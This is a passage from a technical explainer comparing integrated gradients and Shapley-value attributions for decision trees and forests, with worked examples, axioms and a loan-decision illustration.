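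Each split gives a slope for only one feature. To estimate the whole gradient, the program starts at the root with a list of zeros, one for each feature. At each split, it replaces the tested feature's entry with the new estimate. The list it has when it reaches a leaf is the gradient estimate for every input in that leaf. For a single input, the program only has to follow the decision path, as it would to make a prediction.

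For example, take the smooth function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ from the first section, with data spread evenly over the unit square. A tree with three splits, all at 0.5, has these means:

```
0.25  x1 >= 0.5 ?
  no  -> 0.125  x2 >= 0.5 ?
                  no  -> 0.0625
                  yes -> 0.1875
  yes -> 0.375  x2 >= 0.5 ?
                  no  -> 0.1875
                  yes -> 0.5625
```

The root split gives a slope of 2 × (0.375 − 0.125) / 1 = 0.5 for $x_1$. The splits on $x_2$ give slopes of 0.25 in the left half of the square and 0.75 in the right half. The gradient estimates are therefore (0.5, 0.25) on the left and (0.5, 0.75) on the right. These estimates exactly equal the averages of the true gradient, $(x_2, x_1)$, over each half.

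### How much data a slope needs

A slope estimate can be wrong because the true slope varies inside the node or because the branch means are noisy. Smaller nodes reduce the first error but increase the second, since they contain fewer rows and the formula divides by a smaller width.

In the house example, suppose prices within each branch have a standard deviation of 50,000 dollars. With 100 houses in each branch, the standard error of the slope is about 140 dollars per square meter. In a node one tenth as wide, with 10 houses in each branch, the standard error is about 4,500 dollars per square meter, more than twice the slope.

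Wycoff proved that the estimate converges to the true gradient if the function is continuously differentiable and the nodes keep shrinking while the number of rows in each keeps growing. According to Papernotes' *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, an unofficial summary of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, the error shrinks in proportion to $P/\log N$ for $P$ features and $N$ rows, so going from a thousand rows to a million only halves it. The January 2025 version gave a much faster rate, but its proof did not divide the noise by the width of the node.

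The slow rate makes sense because halving a node's width along each of 10 features takes 10 levels of splits. Each level roughly halves the rows per node, so each resulting node has about a thousandth of the original node's rows.

The proof also assumes that the tree splits on each feature in turn, which real training does not do. Wycoff shows that for a linear function and unlimited data, training picks the feature with the largest product of slope and node width. If $x_1$ has a slope of 8 and $x_2$ a slope of 1, the tree splits on $x_1$ three times before the two products are equal. A tree of depth 3 would therefore estimate the slope for $x_2$ as zero.

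A single tree can also predict fairly well while its derivatives are "completely unreliable", as an example in *BooST* (2018) shows. Small changes in the training data affect the derivatives much more than the predictions. *BooST*, which trains trees with smooth splits to estimate derivatives, combines many trees to reduce this problem. Averaging Wycoff's estimates over the trees in a random forest can do the same.

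Adding the trees' estimates doesn't work for boosted trees, because each new tree fits the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose two trees with one split each, added at full weight, approximate $f(x)=x$ between 0 and 1. The first splits at 0.5 and gives the correct slope of 1. The best split for the second is at about 0.19 or 0.81, and either gives a slope estimate of 0.38. The sum is 1.38, so the second tree makes the slope estimate worse even though it improves the predictions.

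### Tree-based integrated gradients

To estimate IG, Wycoff replaces the gradient in the integral with the tree's estimate $G$ and averages it over $M$ random points on the straight-line path:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}G_i\bigl(x'+u_m(x-x')\bigr)$$

Each $u_m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The estimate converges to the IG of the underlying function as the numbers of rows and points both grow.

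In the $x_1x_2$ example, half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on each side of the root split. The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5), which equal the IG of the smooth function. They sum to 1, the change in $x_1x_2$. But the tree's output rises only from 0.0625 to 0.5625, so completeness for the tree would require a sum of 0.5. The crossing sum with the corner rule gives (0.25, 0.25), which meets this requirement.

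The estimator fails when the underlying function itself has jumps. For the two-feature tree with independent, uniform data, it gives (0.8, 1.4) at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), for both tree A and tree B. These attributions sum to 2.2, but the function rises by only 1. At (1, 0.5), where the output is still 0, tree A gives (0.8, 0.7) and tree B gives (0, 0.7), so the attributions also depend on the order of the splits. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this function, and Wycoff leaves open what happens for functions that aren't differentiable.

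Wycoff's demonstration of tree-based IG uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. One random forest was trained to distinguish zeros from eights, and another to distinguish fours from sevens. The attributions were computed with 500 points per path. For zeros and eights, they highlighted the crossing in the middle of the eight and the left and right sides of the zero, but not the upper and lower arcs that both digits share. For fours and sevens, the position of the horizontal bar mattered most.

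These pictures are plausible, but the experiment has no known attributions to compare them with. It also uses classifiers, while the theory is about regression. A related use of the gradient estimates worked much less well when Wycoff turned eight regression problems into classification problems by asking whether each target value was above the median.

### Testing the gradients through active subspaces

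Wycoff's quantitative experiments instead use the gradients to find an active subspace, a small set of directions in the input space along which a function $f$ changes most. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix $\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}$ averaged over the inputs. For example, if $f$ depends only on $x_1+2x_2$, the only such direction is proportional to (1, 2).

In one experiment, Wycoff added the leading directions to eight datasets as new features and retrained trees and forests. For comparison, Wycoff also tried directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the target, and random directions. The root-mean-square errors for single trees of depth 8, from 100-fold cross-validation, include the following:

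| Dataset | No new features | PCA | Active subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| kin40k | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.586 |
| keggu | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.078 |
| concrete | 0.403 | 0.395 | 0.350 |
| bike | 0.405 | 0.407 | 0.402 |
| gas | 0.432 | 0.423 | 0.429 |

The improvement was large on the first two datasets and negligible on the last two, so the slopes contain information about the data in at least some cases.

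Another experiment tested whether the method finds a known direction. Wycoff generated 10 to 10,000 rows of data from a cosine wave along a random direction in two, three and four dimensions, and repeated the test 20 times. The tree method offered most of the best combinations of speed and accuracy. Two of its three competitors, based on Gaussian processes and polynomials, were too slow to use on more than 150 rows.

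The tree method was more accurate and much faster than a neural network in tests with 10, 50 and 100 features, only three of which mattered. Wycoff acknowledges that a different network might have done better. The tests also suit trees, which seldom split on irrelevant features. Wycoff expects that a tree would need to be very deep for functions where every feature matters.

All these tests average over the whole input space. An average can point in the right direction even if the gradient estimates along one applicant's path are inaccurate, so the tests give only indirect support for using the estimates in IG.

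### Explaining the model or the data

Wycoff presents the gradient estimates as a way to interpret the model instead of the data. But by the theorem, the estimates approach the gradient of the function behind the data, while the tree's own gradient remains zero. The model therefore serves as evidence about that function.

The difference matters for a loan decision. Suppose a lender's tree has a node for incomes from 20,000 to 40,000 dollars that splits at 30,000, and the upper branch scores 40 points higher than the lower one. The estimated slope is 2 × 40 / 20,000 = 0.004 points per dollar. If one applicant earns 29,900 and another earns 30,100, tree-based IG attributes 0.8 points to the difference in income, although the lender's model gave the second applicant 40 points more.

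A refusal letter should report the 40 points, because that is what the lender's model did. The 0.8 points would be more useful to a researcher studying how repayment varies with income, because borrowers just above and below 30,000 are probably much alike. It doesn't matter to this researcher that the 0.8 points fail completeness, since the tree's prediction is only an estimate. As Chen and colleagues point out, many different models may represent the same natural process equally well.

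*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance for analysts who have no access to the model, using only the data and the model's predictions. Because it cannot query the model on new inputs, its attributions are necessarily "true to the data". Lenders have their own models, so they do not face this limitation.

### Differentiable stand-ins

Another approach is to build a differentiable model that approximates the tree and apply ordinary IG to it. The simplest such model keeps the tree's structure but replaces each yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *FOCUS* (2019) makes this replacement in trained tree ensembles to search for input changes that would alter the prediction.

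For the two-feature tree, the stand-in is $\sigma(k(x_1-0.3))\,\sigma(k(x_2-0.6))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $k$ sets its steepness. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives:

| Steepness $k$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the curves get steeper, the attributions approach the crossing sum, (0, 1). But numerical integration can miss very steep curves, just as it misses jumps. With gentler curves, the attributions explain a different function from the tree's.

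*Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) smooths the output of a fitted forest and finds that this can substantially improve its accuracy. That is a good reason to use the smoothed forest for predictions, but if a lender still uses the original, attributions for the smoothed one explain scores that no applicant received. Training a differentiable tree from scratch has the same drawback, because it produces a different model from the one in use. In *Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation*, Mao and colleagues (2025) gradually sharpen soft choices into hard ones during training, and their trees are on average 7.54% more accurate than those of CART, the standard algorithm.

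The stand-in can also be a neural network trained to reproduce the tree's predictions. An ordinary network is continuous, so where the tree's prediction jumps at a threshold, the network must be wrong somewhere nearby by at least about half the size of the jump. Kumar (2026) proves a related result in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, showing that a box with hard edges has infinite complexity under a standard measure of function complexity for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

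The errors of a stand-in affect its attributions in two ways. The sum is off by the error at the explained input minus the error at the baseline, which is easy to check. The division between features can also be wrong, and the size of the prediction errors puts no limit on how wrong it is. For example, add a tiny ripple to the stand-in with $k=50$:

$$0.001\,\sin\bigl(1000\,(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$$

This changes the output by at most 0.001 anywhere, and not at all along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where $x_1=x_2$. But it raises the slope for $x_1$ by 1 and lowers the slope for $x_2$ by 1 everywhere on the path, so the attributions change from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

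A network is unlikely to learn this particular ripple, but correlated features cause the same problem in practice. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal in every training row, the network can add any moderate multiple of $x_1-x_2$ with almost no effect on its training error, and each multiple gives different attributions. Training the network on hybrid inputs as well would help, and the tree can label as many of those as needed.

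*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open language models can explain closed ones, measures two kinds of agreement separately. Prediction fidelity compares the models' outputs, and attribution fidelity compares how much removing one part of the input changes each output. The paper calls high prediction fidelity with low attribution fidelity "a critical failure mode".

*Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (2026) describes an image network trained to imitate an AI system that grades students' graphs. The researchers applied integrated gradients to this stand-in. On 60 held-out images, its scores agreed only to a limited extent with the grader's. The paper warns that even close agreement would not prove that both models rely on the same parts of the image.

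A model that closely imitates another doesn't necessarily predict the data well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple models could closely imitate a neural network but lose the predictive advantage that justified using it. In several cases, the simple models predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

These studies use stand-ins for neural networks, which may be the only option when the original network's internals are inaccessible. For a tree, the crossing sum gives the limit of the soft splits directly, and Hentschel's numerical version uses only the tree's predictions. A stand-in is still useful for tasks that need a gradient at every input, such as the search in *FOCUS*, but it adds avoidable error when explaining the tree's own predictions.

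## Why the two approaches give different answers for the same tree

For the two-feature tree with the explained input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the baseline Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) and the crossing sum is (0, 1). Both results are exact, so they differ because the methods measure different things. Baseline Shapley and IG always agree for some models, and the reason helps explain why they differ for trees.

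### Where the methods agree

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that IG and baseline Shapley agree whenever the model is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of a single feature. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which each feature appears at most once per product, such as $2x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$.

One example is a firm that buys a good from abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. If the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises from 4 to 90. Both methods attribute 8.6 of the 86-point rise to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

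The two approaches agree when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$. Changing feature $i$ from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ then changes the output by $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x'_i)$, whatever the values of the other features, so the order of the changes and the path between the inputs make no difference. Boosted models in which every tree has a single split have this form, so an analyst doesn't need to choose between the methods for those models.

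Baseline Shapley values are IG applied to the multilinear extension, which interpolates between the model's outputs at the hybrid inputs. A multilinear model already equals this interpolation everywhere between the baseline and the input, so the two calculations are the same.

Ward and colleagues give a geometric argument for products of two features, such as $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), plotted with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, the height of the path. The attribution of $x_1$ is therefore the area under the path, which is ½ for the straight line.

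Baseline Shapley averages two paths along the edges of the square. The area under the path is 0 when $x_1$ changes first, along the bottom edge, and 1 when $x_2$ changes first, along the top edge, so the average is ½, the same as for the straight line. Ward and colleagues extend this to more features by pairing each order with its reverse, because the two paths deviate from the straight line in opposite directions and the deviations cancel.

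The argument fails for $x_1x_2^2$, whose derivative with respect to $x_1$ is the square of the height. The integral of this derivative is still 0 along the bottom edge and 1 along the top, which average to ½, but it is ⅓ along the diagonal. Sun and Sundararajan proved that if the methods agree on a smooth function for every pair of inputs, the function must be a sum of one-feature functions and a multilinear function.

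For some pairs of inputs, the methods also agree on other functions. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) proved this in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* for products in which every factor is the same function of how far its feature has moved from the baseline to the explained input. For example, with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (1, 1), both methods divide the change in $x_1^2x_2^2$ equally between the two features. With baseline (1, 0) and explained input (2, 1), the factors are no longer identical in this sense, and IG gives (1.17, 2.83) while baseline Shapley gives (1.5, 2.5).

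The two-feature tree is also a product of two factors, but one jumps at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. If both jumped at 0.5, they would be identical, and IG with the corner rule would agree with baseline Shapley.

### The leaf rule for integrated gradients

Like Shapley values, crossing sums can be computed one leaf at a time. Suppose that, as the straight-line path goes from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$, it meets the leaf's conditions on feature $j$ from $\alpha=e_j$ to $\alpha=l_j$. Set $e_j=0$ if the baseline already meets those conditions, and $l_j=1$ if the explained input still does. The path is inside the leaf only while it meets the conditions on every feature, which means from $e=\max_j e_j$ to $l=\min_j l_j$. If $e<l$ and there are no ties, a leaf with score $c$ contributes

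$$\mathrm{IG}_i=c\,\mathbf{1}[e_i=e>0]-c\,\mathbf{1}[l_i=l<1]$$

The last feature to enter its range for the leaf gets $c$, and the first feature to leave its range gets $-c$. If $e\ge l$, the path leaves one feature's range before it reaches another's, so it never enters the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing.

Adding these contributions over all leaves gives the crossing sum. At each crossing, the path leaves one leaf and enters another through the same threshold. That threshold's feature receives the new leaf's score minus the old leaf's score, which equals the jump in the output.

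In the two-feature tree, the leaf with score 1 has $e_1=0.3$ and $e_2=0.6$. The path enters this leaf when $x_2$ crosses its threshold and never leaves, so $x_2$ gets the full score of 1. The Shapley leaf rule divides the score equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, because it depends only on whether each input meets the leaf's conditions, not on when the path meets them.

When the path crosses at most one of the leaf's thresholds per feature, the two leaf rules differ only in that IG uses the order in which the path crosses the thresholds, while baseline Shapley averages over all orders. If the crossings came in random order, a feature's average credit under IG would equal its share under the Shapley leaf rule.

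If the path crosses at most one threshold per feature, this is true of the whole tree, and the crossing sum gives each feature's marginal contribution when the features are changed in the order of their crossings. Unlike the order behind decision-path attributions, this order doesn't depend on the tree's layout.

The methods also evaluate the tree at different points. The table shows three trees that output 1 in a single leaf and 0 elsewhere, with attributions for the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1):

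| Leaf with score 1 | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1\ge 0.3$ and $x_2\ge 0.6$ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| $x_1\ge 0.3$ and $x_2<0.2$ | (0, 0) | (½, −½) |
| $0.4\le x_1<0.8$ and $x_2\ge 0.6$ | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the second tree, the leaf contains the hybrid input (1, 0), but the straight line never enters the leaf. In the third tree, the line enters the leaf when $x_2$ reaches 0.6 and exits when $x_1$ reaches 0.8, but the leaf contains neither of the two inputs and neither hybrid. As Hama and colleagues point out, baseline Shapley depends only on the corners of the box between the two inputs, while IG depends only on its diagonal.

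The IG attributions for the third tree might seem odd to someone comparing two real applicants, because both get the same score and swapping any features between them doesn't change it. The attributions of −1 and 1 come entirely from a leaf that contains neither applicant.

Averaging over baselines narrows the gap between the methods because the crossing order can vary with the baseline. For the two-feature tree with uniform baselines, the average attributions were (0.21, 0.51) for Shapley and about (0.146, 0.574) for IG. The whole difference comes from the 18% of baselines that fail both tests.

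### From one method to the other in small steps

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing each feature's move into $m$ equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. With $m=1$, this is baseline Shapley. As $m$ grows, taking the steps in random order moves the features almost in parallel, so the path stays close to the diagonal and, for smooth functions, the result approaches IG.

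For $x_1x_2^2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the share of $x_1$ is

$$\frac13+\frac1{6m}$$

This is ½ with one step, 0.42 with two and 0.35 with ten, and it approaches IG's ⅓.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) turns this idea into an attribution method. Its convergence theorem assumes a smooth function and leaves out tree ensembles, but the attributions for the two-feature tree can be calculated directly. With ten steps per feature, $x_1$ reaches its threshold at its third step and $x_2$ at its sixth. The third step of $x_1$ comes after the sixth step of $x_2$ with probability 0.085, so the attributions are (0.085, 0.915). With 100 steps per feature, the attribution of $x_1$ is below 0.0001.

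This calculation also supports the corner rule. If both thresholds are 0.5, each feature needs the same number of steps to reach its threshold, so each is equally likely to get there last, and the attributions are (½, ½) for any number of steps. More generally, features that tie on the straight line are equally likely to reach their thresholds in any order, and the corner rule averages over all these orders equally.

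Belahcen and Mussard compared the one-step and many-step versions on an XGBoost model of credit risk. They paired each of 138 low-scoring applicants with a modified copy that the model would score highly. The two versions ranked the changed features differently for 17 applicants (12.3%). Only about 2.5 features changed per applicant on average, which left little room for the rankings to differ. They could disagree more when more features change.

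### Changing a feature's scale

Suppose we cube $x_2$ in the two-feature tree and change its threshold from 0.6 to $0.6^3=0.216$. Every prediction stays the same. But on the straight line in the new coordinates, the cubed feature crosses its threshold at 0.216, before $x_1$ crosses at 0.3, so the crossing sum changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

The baseline Shapley values are still (½, ½), because each hybrid input takes each feature's value from either the baseline or the input being explained. The values in between are never used, so any increasing transformation leaves the attributions unchanged. After a nonlinear transformation, a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones, so IG effectively follows a different path, as Ward and colleagues explain.

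Integrated gradients can give a different attribution if income is measured on a logarithmic scale, as it often is in practice. Suppose a tree approves applicants with an income of at least 40,000 dollars and at least 4 years of credit history. The baseline has an income of 20,000 dollars and no credit history, and the explained applicant has 80,000 dollars and 10 years. In dollars, income crosses its threshold a third of the way along the path, and credit history crosses at 40%. The tree's decision changes only at the second crossing, so credit history receives the entire attribution. On a logarithmic scale, income crosses halfway along the path, after credit history, so income receives the entire attribution.

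IG satisfies affine scale invariance, so switching from dollars to cents or from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change its attributions. Sun and Sundararajan argue that this matters because many features have no natural unit or zero point. The same argument applies to nonlinear scales, at least for trees. A tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold a value is on, so the fitted tree gives no reason to measure income in dollars rather than log dollars.

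An analyst can settle which scale to use by replacing each value with its percentile in the training data. The attributions then depend on the training data instead of the original scale, and the analyst still has to justify using percentiles rather than dollars.

Yes-or-no features raise a similar problem, since the position of a threshold between 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Belahcen and Mussard avoid meaningless intermediate values by blending the model's outputs for the old and new categories, so halfway through the change the output is the average of the two. The result depends only on the outputs for real categories, so the threshold's position doesn't affect it.

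### More of a feature, less credit for it

For the two-feature tree, a higher $x_1$ can raise the output but never lower it. One might therefore expect that raising $x_1$ while keeping $x_2$ fixed would never reduce the attribution of $x_1$. This requirement is demand monotonicity, a term from the economics of cost sharing, where a user who demands more of a service shouldn't pay less. Baseline Shapley satisfies it, but IG does not. With the baseline (0, 0) and $x_2=1$, the attributions are:

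| $x_1$ | Prediction | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0.4 | 1 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| 0.5 | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| 0.6 | 1 | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| 1.0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |

The path crosses the $x_1$ threshold at $0.3/x_1$ and the $x_2$ threshold at 0.6. When $x_1=0.4$, it crosses the $x_1$ threshold last, at 0.75, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. When $x_1=1$, it crosses the $x_1$ threshold first, at 0.3, so $x_1$ gets none. The credit switches at $x_1=0.5$, where the two crossings coincide, even though the prediction is 1 on both sides.

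If $x_1$ is income, a pay rise could change an approved applicant's explanation from "income" to "credit history" without affecting the decision. When approval requires passing both tests, IG credits the test that the applicant passed by the smaller margin, relative to how far that feature moved from the baseline. A sensible interpretation is that a higher income makes the income test less of a bottleneck.

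Sundararajan and Najmi interpret IG similarly for $\min(x_1,x_2)$. With baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), IG gives all the credit to $x_2$, which they call the critical variable. They mistakenly report baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. Their formula gives ½ to each feature, because the minimum is 0 at both hybrids, (5, 0) and (0, 1).

However, the bottleneck interpretation doesn't apply to every tree. If approval requires passing only one of the two tests, the output jumps at the first crossing, so IG credits the test that the applicant passed by the larger relative margin. An applicant would need to know how the tree combines the tests to understand the attribution.

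IG does satisfy a weaker condition, which Sun and Sundararajan call conditional nonnegativity. If the output never falls when a feature rises, and the feature is higher in the explained input than in the baseline, the feature's attribution can't be negative. In the example, the attribution of $x_1$ drops to zero but doesn't become negative.

Averaging over baselines makes the change gradual but doesn't restore demand monotonicity. With uniform baselines and $x_2=1$, the average IG attribution of $x_1$ falls from 0.30 just above the threshold to 0.255 at $x_1=0.4$ and 0.146 at $x_1=1$. The interventional Shapley value is 0.21 over the same range.

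### Where attributions jump

Sarpong and Commey list continuity among the properties that researchers have proposed for attribution methods. A method is continuous if small changes in the explained input change its attributions only slightly. No method that satisfies completeness can be continuous for a tree, because the attributions must add up to a difference in the tree's output, which jumps at thresholds. A more useful test is whether the attributions also jump elsewhere.

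Interventional Shapley values are constant within each cell of the threshold grid, so they jump only at thresholds. IG attributions can also jump when no feature crosses a threshold. For the two-feature tree, this happens along the line $x_2=2x_1$, which runs from the baseline through the corner at (0.3, 0.6) into the region where the prediction is 1. The inputs (0.49, 1) and (0.51, 1) are on opposite sides of this line and get IG attributions of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

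Every corner where the order of the crossings affects the attributions has a similar line behind it, running directly away from the baseline, and the attributions jump when the input crosses that line. Changing the baseline moves the lines, so averaging over many baselines smooths out the jumps.

A lender that wants to tell applicants what would change their explanation can point to specific thresholds if it uses interventional values. If it uses IG, it would also have to describe feature combinations that have no role in the tree's decisions.

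### Proportionality

The main axiom in favor of IG is proportionality. If a function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is all zeros, each attribution should be proportional to the feature's value. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1), where the output is 216. IG gives 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

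Proportionality is appealing when the features are interchangeable parts of one quantity. If a credit score depends only on total debt, an applicant who owes $50,000 on one loan and $10,000 on another might expect the first loan to account for five times as much of the score as the second.

Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, showed that no cost-sharing method can satisfy additivity, dummy, demand monotonicity and proportionality together. Additivity requires that the shares for a sum of two cost functions equal the sums of their separate shares. If a method that satisfies additivity and dummy also must not depend on units, demand monotonicity leads to averages over orders, such as the Shapley value, while proportionality leads to the cost-sharing version of IG.

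Friedman and Moulin's third method, serial cost sharing, satisfies demand monotonicity but depends on the units in which features are measured. Ward and colleagues describe its path as one on which all features increase at the same rate until each reaches its final value. Income would therefore reach its final value sooner if it were measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, which could change the attributions.

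Sundararajan and Najmi used these results to characterize both methods for models with bounded derivatives. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) lists the axioms side by side. Both methods satisfy dummy, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance, and the lists differ only in one axiom, which is demand monotonicity for baseline Shapley and proportionality for IG.

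Satisfying proportionality gives IG no real advantage on trees. Proportionality applies only to functions of the sum of the features, and a tree with two or more features can't be such a function unless its output is constant. If the output changed when $x_1+x_2$ reached 1, the border would be a slanted line, but a tree's borders are all perpendicular to an axis. Demand monotonicity, which IG violates, does apply to many trees, including the two-feature tree.

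Proportionality could still matter for an ensemble that closely approximates a function of total debt. Its crossing sums may be roughly proportional to the individual debts, but accurate predictions don't guarantee this, as the example of approximating $x_1+x_2$ with a tree showed.

### Hybrid inputs and the straight line

Baseline Shapley uses the outer corners of the box between the two inputs, which may be far from any training data when features are correlated. The stronger argument for IG is that it doesn't use these corners.

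Suppose everyone with $x_1\ge 0.8$ has $x_2\ge 0.4$. If we change the two-feature tree so that it also outputs 1 when $x_1\ge 0.8$ and $x_2<0.4$, the prediction stays the same for every real person, but the output for the hybrid (1, 0) changes from 0 to 1. The baseline Shapley values therefore change from (½, ½) to (1, 0). The crossing sum remains (0, 1) because the straight line never enters the changed region.

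Ward and colleagues argue that a straight line usually stays closer to the data than the paths along the edges of the box, and this is true for the strongly correlated data in their simulations. The argument is strongest when the data fill a convex region, one that contains the whole line between any two of its points. Strongly correlated data, for example, form an elongated cloud. The line between two opposite ends stays within the cloud, while the hybrids can be well outside it.

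But real data often have gaps or curved shapes. Consider a 20-year-old student who works 10 hours a week and a 70-year-old retiree who works 5. The midpoint of IG's straight path between them is a 45-year-old who works 7.5 hours a week, which is much less common. Baseline Shapley's hybrids are a 20-year-old who works 5 hours and a 70-year-old who works 10, both quite ordinary. Here, baseline Shapley uses more realistic inputs than IG.

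If the tree has a leaf for middle-aged people who work few hours, IG can give age and hours large attributions that partly cancel, as in the third tree of the leaf-rule table. The training data may contain few such people, so the leaf's score could be unreliable. The corner rule also reintroduces hybrids when several yes-or-no features change at once.

A curved path could avoid some of these problems. Sarpong and Commey list versions of IG whose paths adapt to the model or come from a generative model of the data. Ward and colleagues suggest following the most likely sequence of changes from the baseline to the explained input. This path would suit a question about how someone could realistically get from one state to the other, but it requires estimating how likely each change is. Errors in those estimates could make the attributions wrong, and a nonlinear change of scale could still affect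 them.

Hama and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. They start from cohort Shapley, which defines $v(S)$ as the average prediction for real rows similar to the explained input on the features in $S$. Their faster version gives each row a weight that shrinks gradually if the row is dissimilar, and applies IG to the weighted average. It takes derivatives with respect to the weights' settings rather than the features, so it works for trees. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows times the number of features. However, the analyst must decide what counts as similar, and the method can credit features that the model doesn't use.

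Ward and colleagues conclude that neither baseline Shapley nor IG is better in general. They recommend Shapley values when it is meaningful to switch features completely from one value to another, and IG's straight-line path when it is meaningful to change them gradually.

For two loan applicants, switching a feature's value completely is easier to interpret, because neither applicant gradually becomes the other. It makes sense to ask what the lender would have decided if the first applicant had the second one's income, and Baseline Shapley answers this kind of question. Its answer doesn't depend on the scale used for income. Unrealistic combinations of the two applicants' features remain a problem, but the lender can reduce it by choosing baselines that resemble the applicant in most respects.

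A gradual change makes more sense for, say, a model of a machine that heats up while its pressure rises, but the real temperature and pressure are still unlikely to follow a straight line. If an engineer has measured the actual path, adding up the jumps along it would show which feature caused each change in the model's output.

### Properties of the methods

The table compares the methods for trees, with conditional Shapley values computed from exact averages and ties in the crossing sum resolved by the corner rule. "Not always" means the property can fail for some trees or data. The table omits proportionality because it does not apply meaningfully to trees.

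| Property | Decision path | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Crossing sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prediction | training mean | training mean | background mean | data mean | prediction at the baseline |
| Same attributions for trees that compute the same function | not always | not always | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero for features that the function doesn't depend on | not always | not always | yes | not always | yes |
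| Demand monotonicity | not always | not always | yes | not always | not always |
| Unchanged by nonlinear increasing rescaling | yes | yes | yes | yes | not always |
| Where attributions can change | leaf borders | thresholds | thresholds | anywhere | thresholds and lines behind corners |
| What the calculation uses | node means | leaf scores and training counts | hybrid inputs | real rows | points on or next to the straight line |

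## What experiments comparing the methods have found

Interventional Shapley values and the crossing sum can give completely different attributions for the same prediction, but the proofs don't show how much they differ on models trained on data. Three experiments compared both kinds of method on the same trees. All three come from researchers who developed an integrated gradients method for trees, so it matters what each one measured.

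### Adding data around two clouds

Ward and colleagues generated 600 points from two bell-shaped clouds, centered at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and stretched along the diagonal that joins them. They trained a forest of randomized trees to predict each point's class, which changes about halfway between the clouds. For 20 points on the diagonal, interventional Shapley and GIG both gave the two features nearly equal credit.

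The researchers then added 25, 100 or 200 points spread uniformly over a wider area and retrained the forest, keeping the original 600 points as the background data. With 100 added points, interventional Shapley attributed more than twice as much to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ for some of the explained points, and with 200, up to six times as much. GIG's attributions changed far less.

Ward and colleagues see this as a sign that interventional values are sensitive to model uncertainty. The values depend on hybrid inputs such as (1, 0), where the first forest had almost no data, so its output was little more than a guess. With only 25 extra points, that output depends heavily on where the points fall. The straight line from one cloud to the other stays where data is plentiful.

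But the forest itself had changed, and interventional values are supposed to reflect that. The formula behind the simulated classes shows which way they should have moved. The probability of the second class is

$$P(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\bigl(8\,(x_2-g(x_1))\bigr),\qquad g(x_1)=1-x_1-(4x_1-2)^{11}$$

The border between the classes crosses the diagonal at a right angle but becomes almost vertical farther from it. The probability is therefore practically 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and practically 1 at (1, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the baseline Shapley values of the true probability are (1, 0), while integrated gradients gives about (0.5, 0.5).

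The extra data moved the interventional Shapley values toward those computed from the true function, while the GIG values were already close to their true-function counterparts. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley credit was equal at the start because of how the first forest happened to predict in the corners without data.

The experiment shows that interventional values respond to data far from the explained points. It doesn't show that they are unstable, which would require drawing the same number of extra points many times and measuring how much the attributions vary. The sensitivity can still be a practical problem. A lender that retrains its model with a few unusual applicants might have to give ordinary applicants different reasons for its decisions, even though their scores hardly changed. But an auditor checking how the model treats unusual applicants would want to see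 the change.

### The ovals test

Merrill and colleagues compared GIG with TreeExplainer, the part of the SHAP software that runs TreeSHAP. They drew points uniformly from two overlapping ovals, one higher than the other, and trained an XGBoost classifier with 50 trees of depth 6 to predict which oval each point came from. Both ovals are equally likely in the overlap, so the model's score there is near zero.

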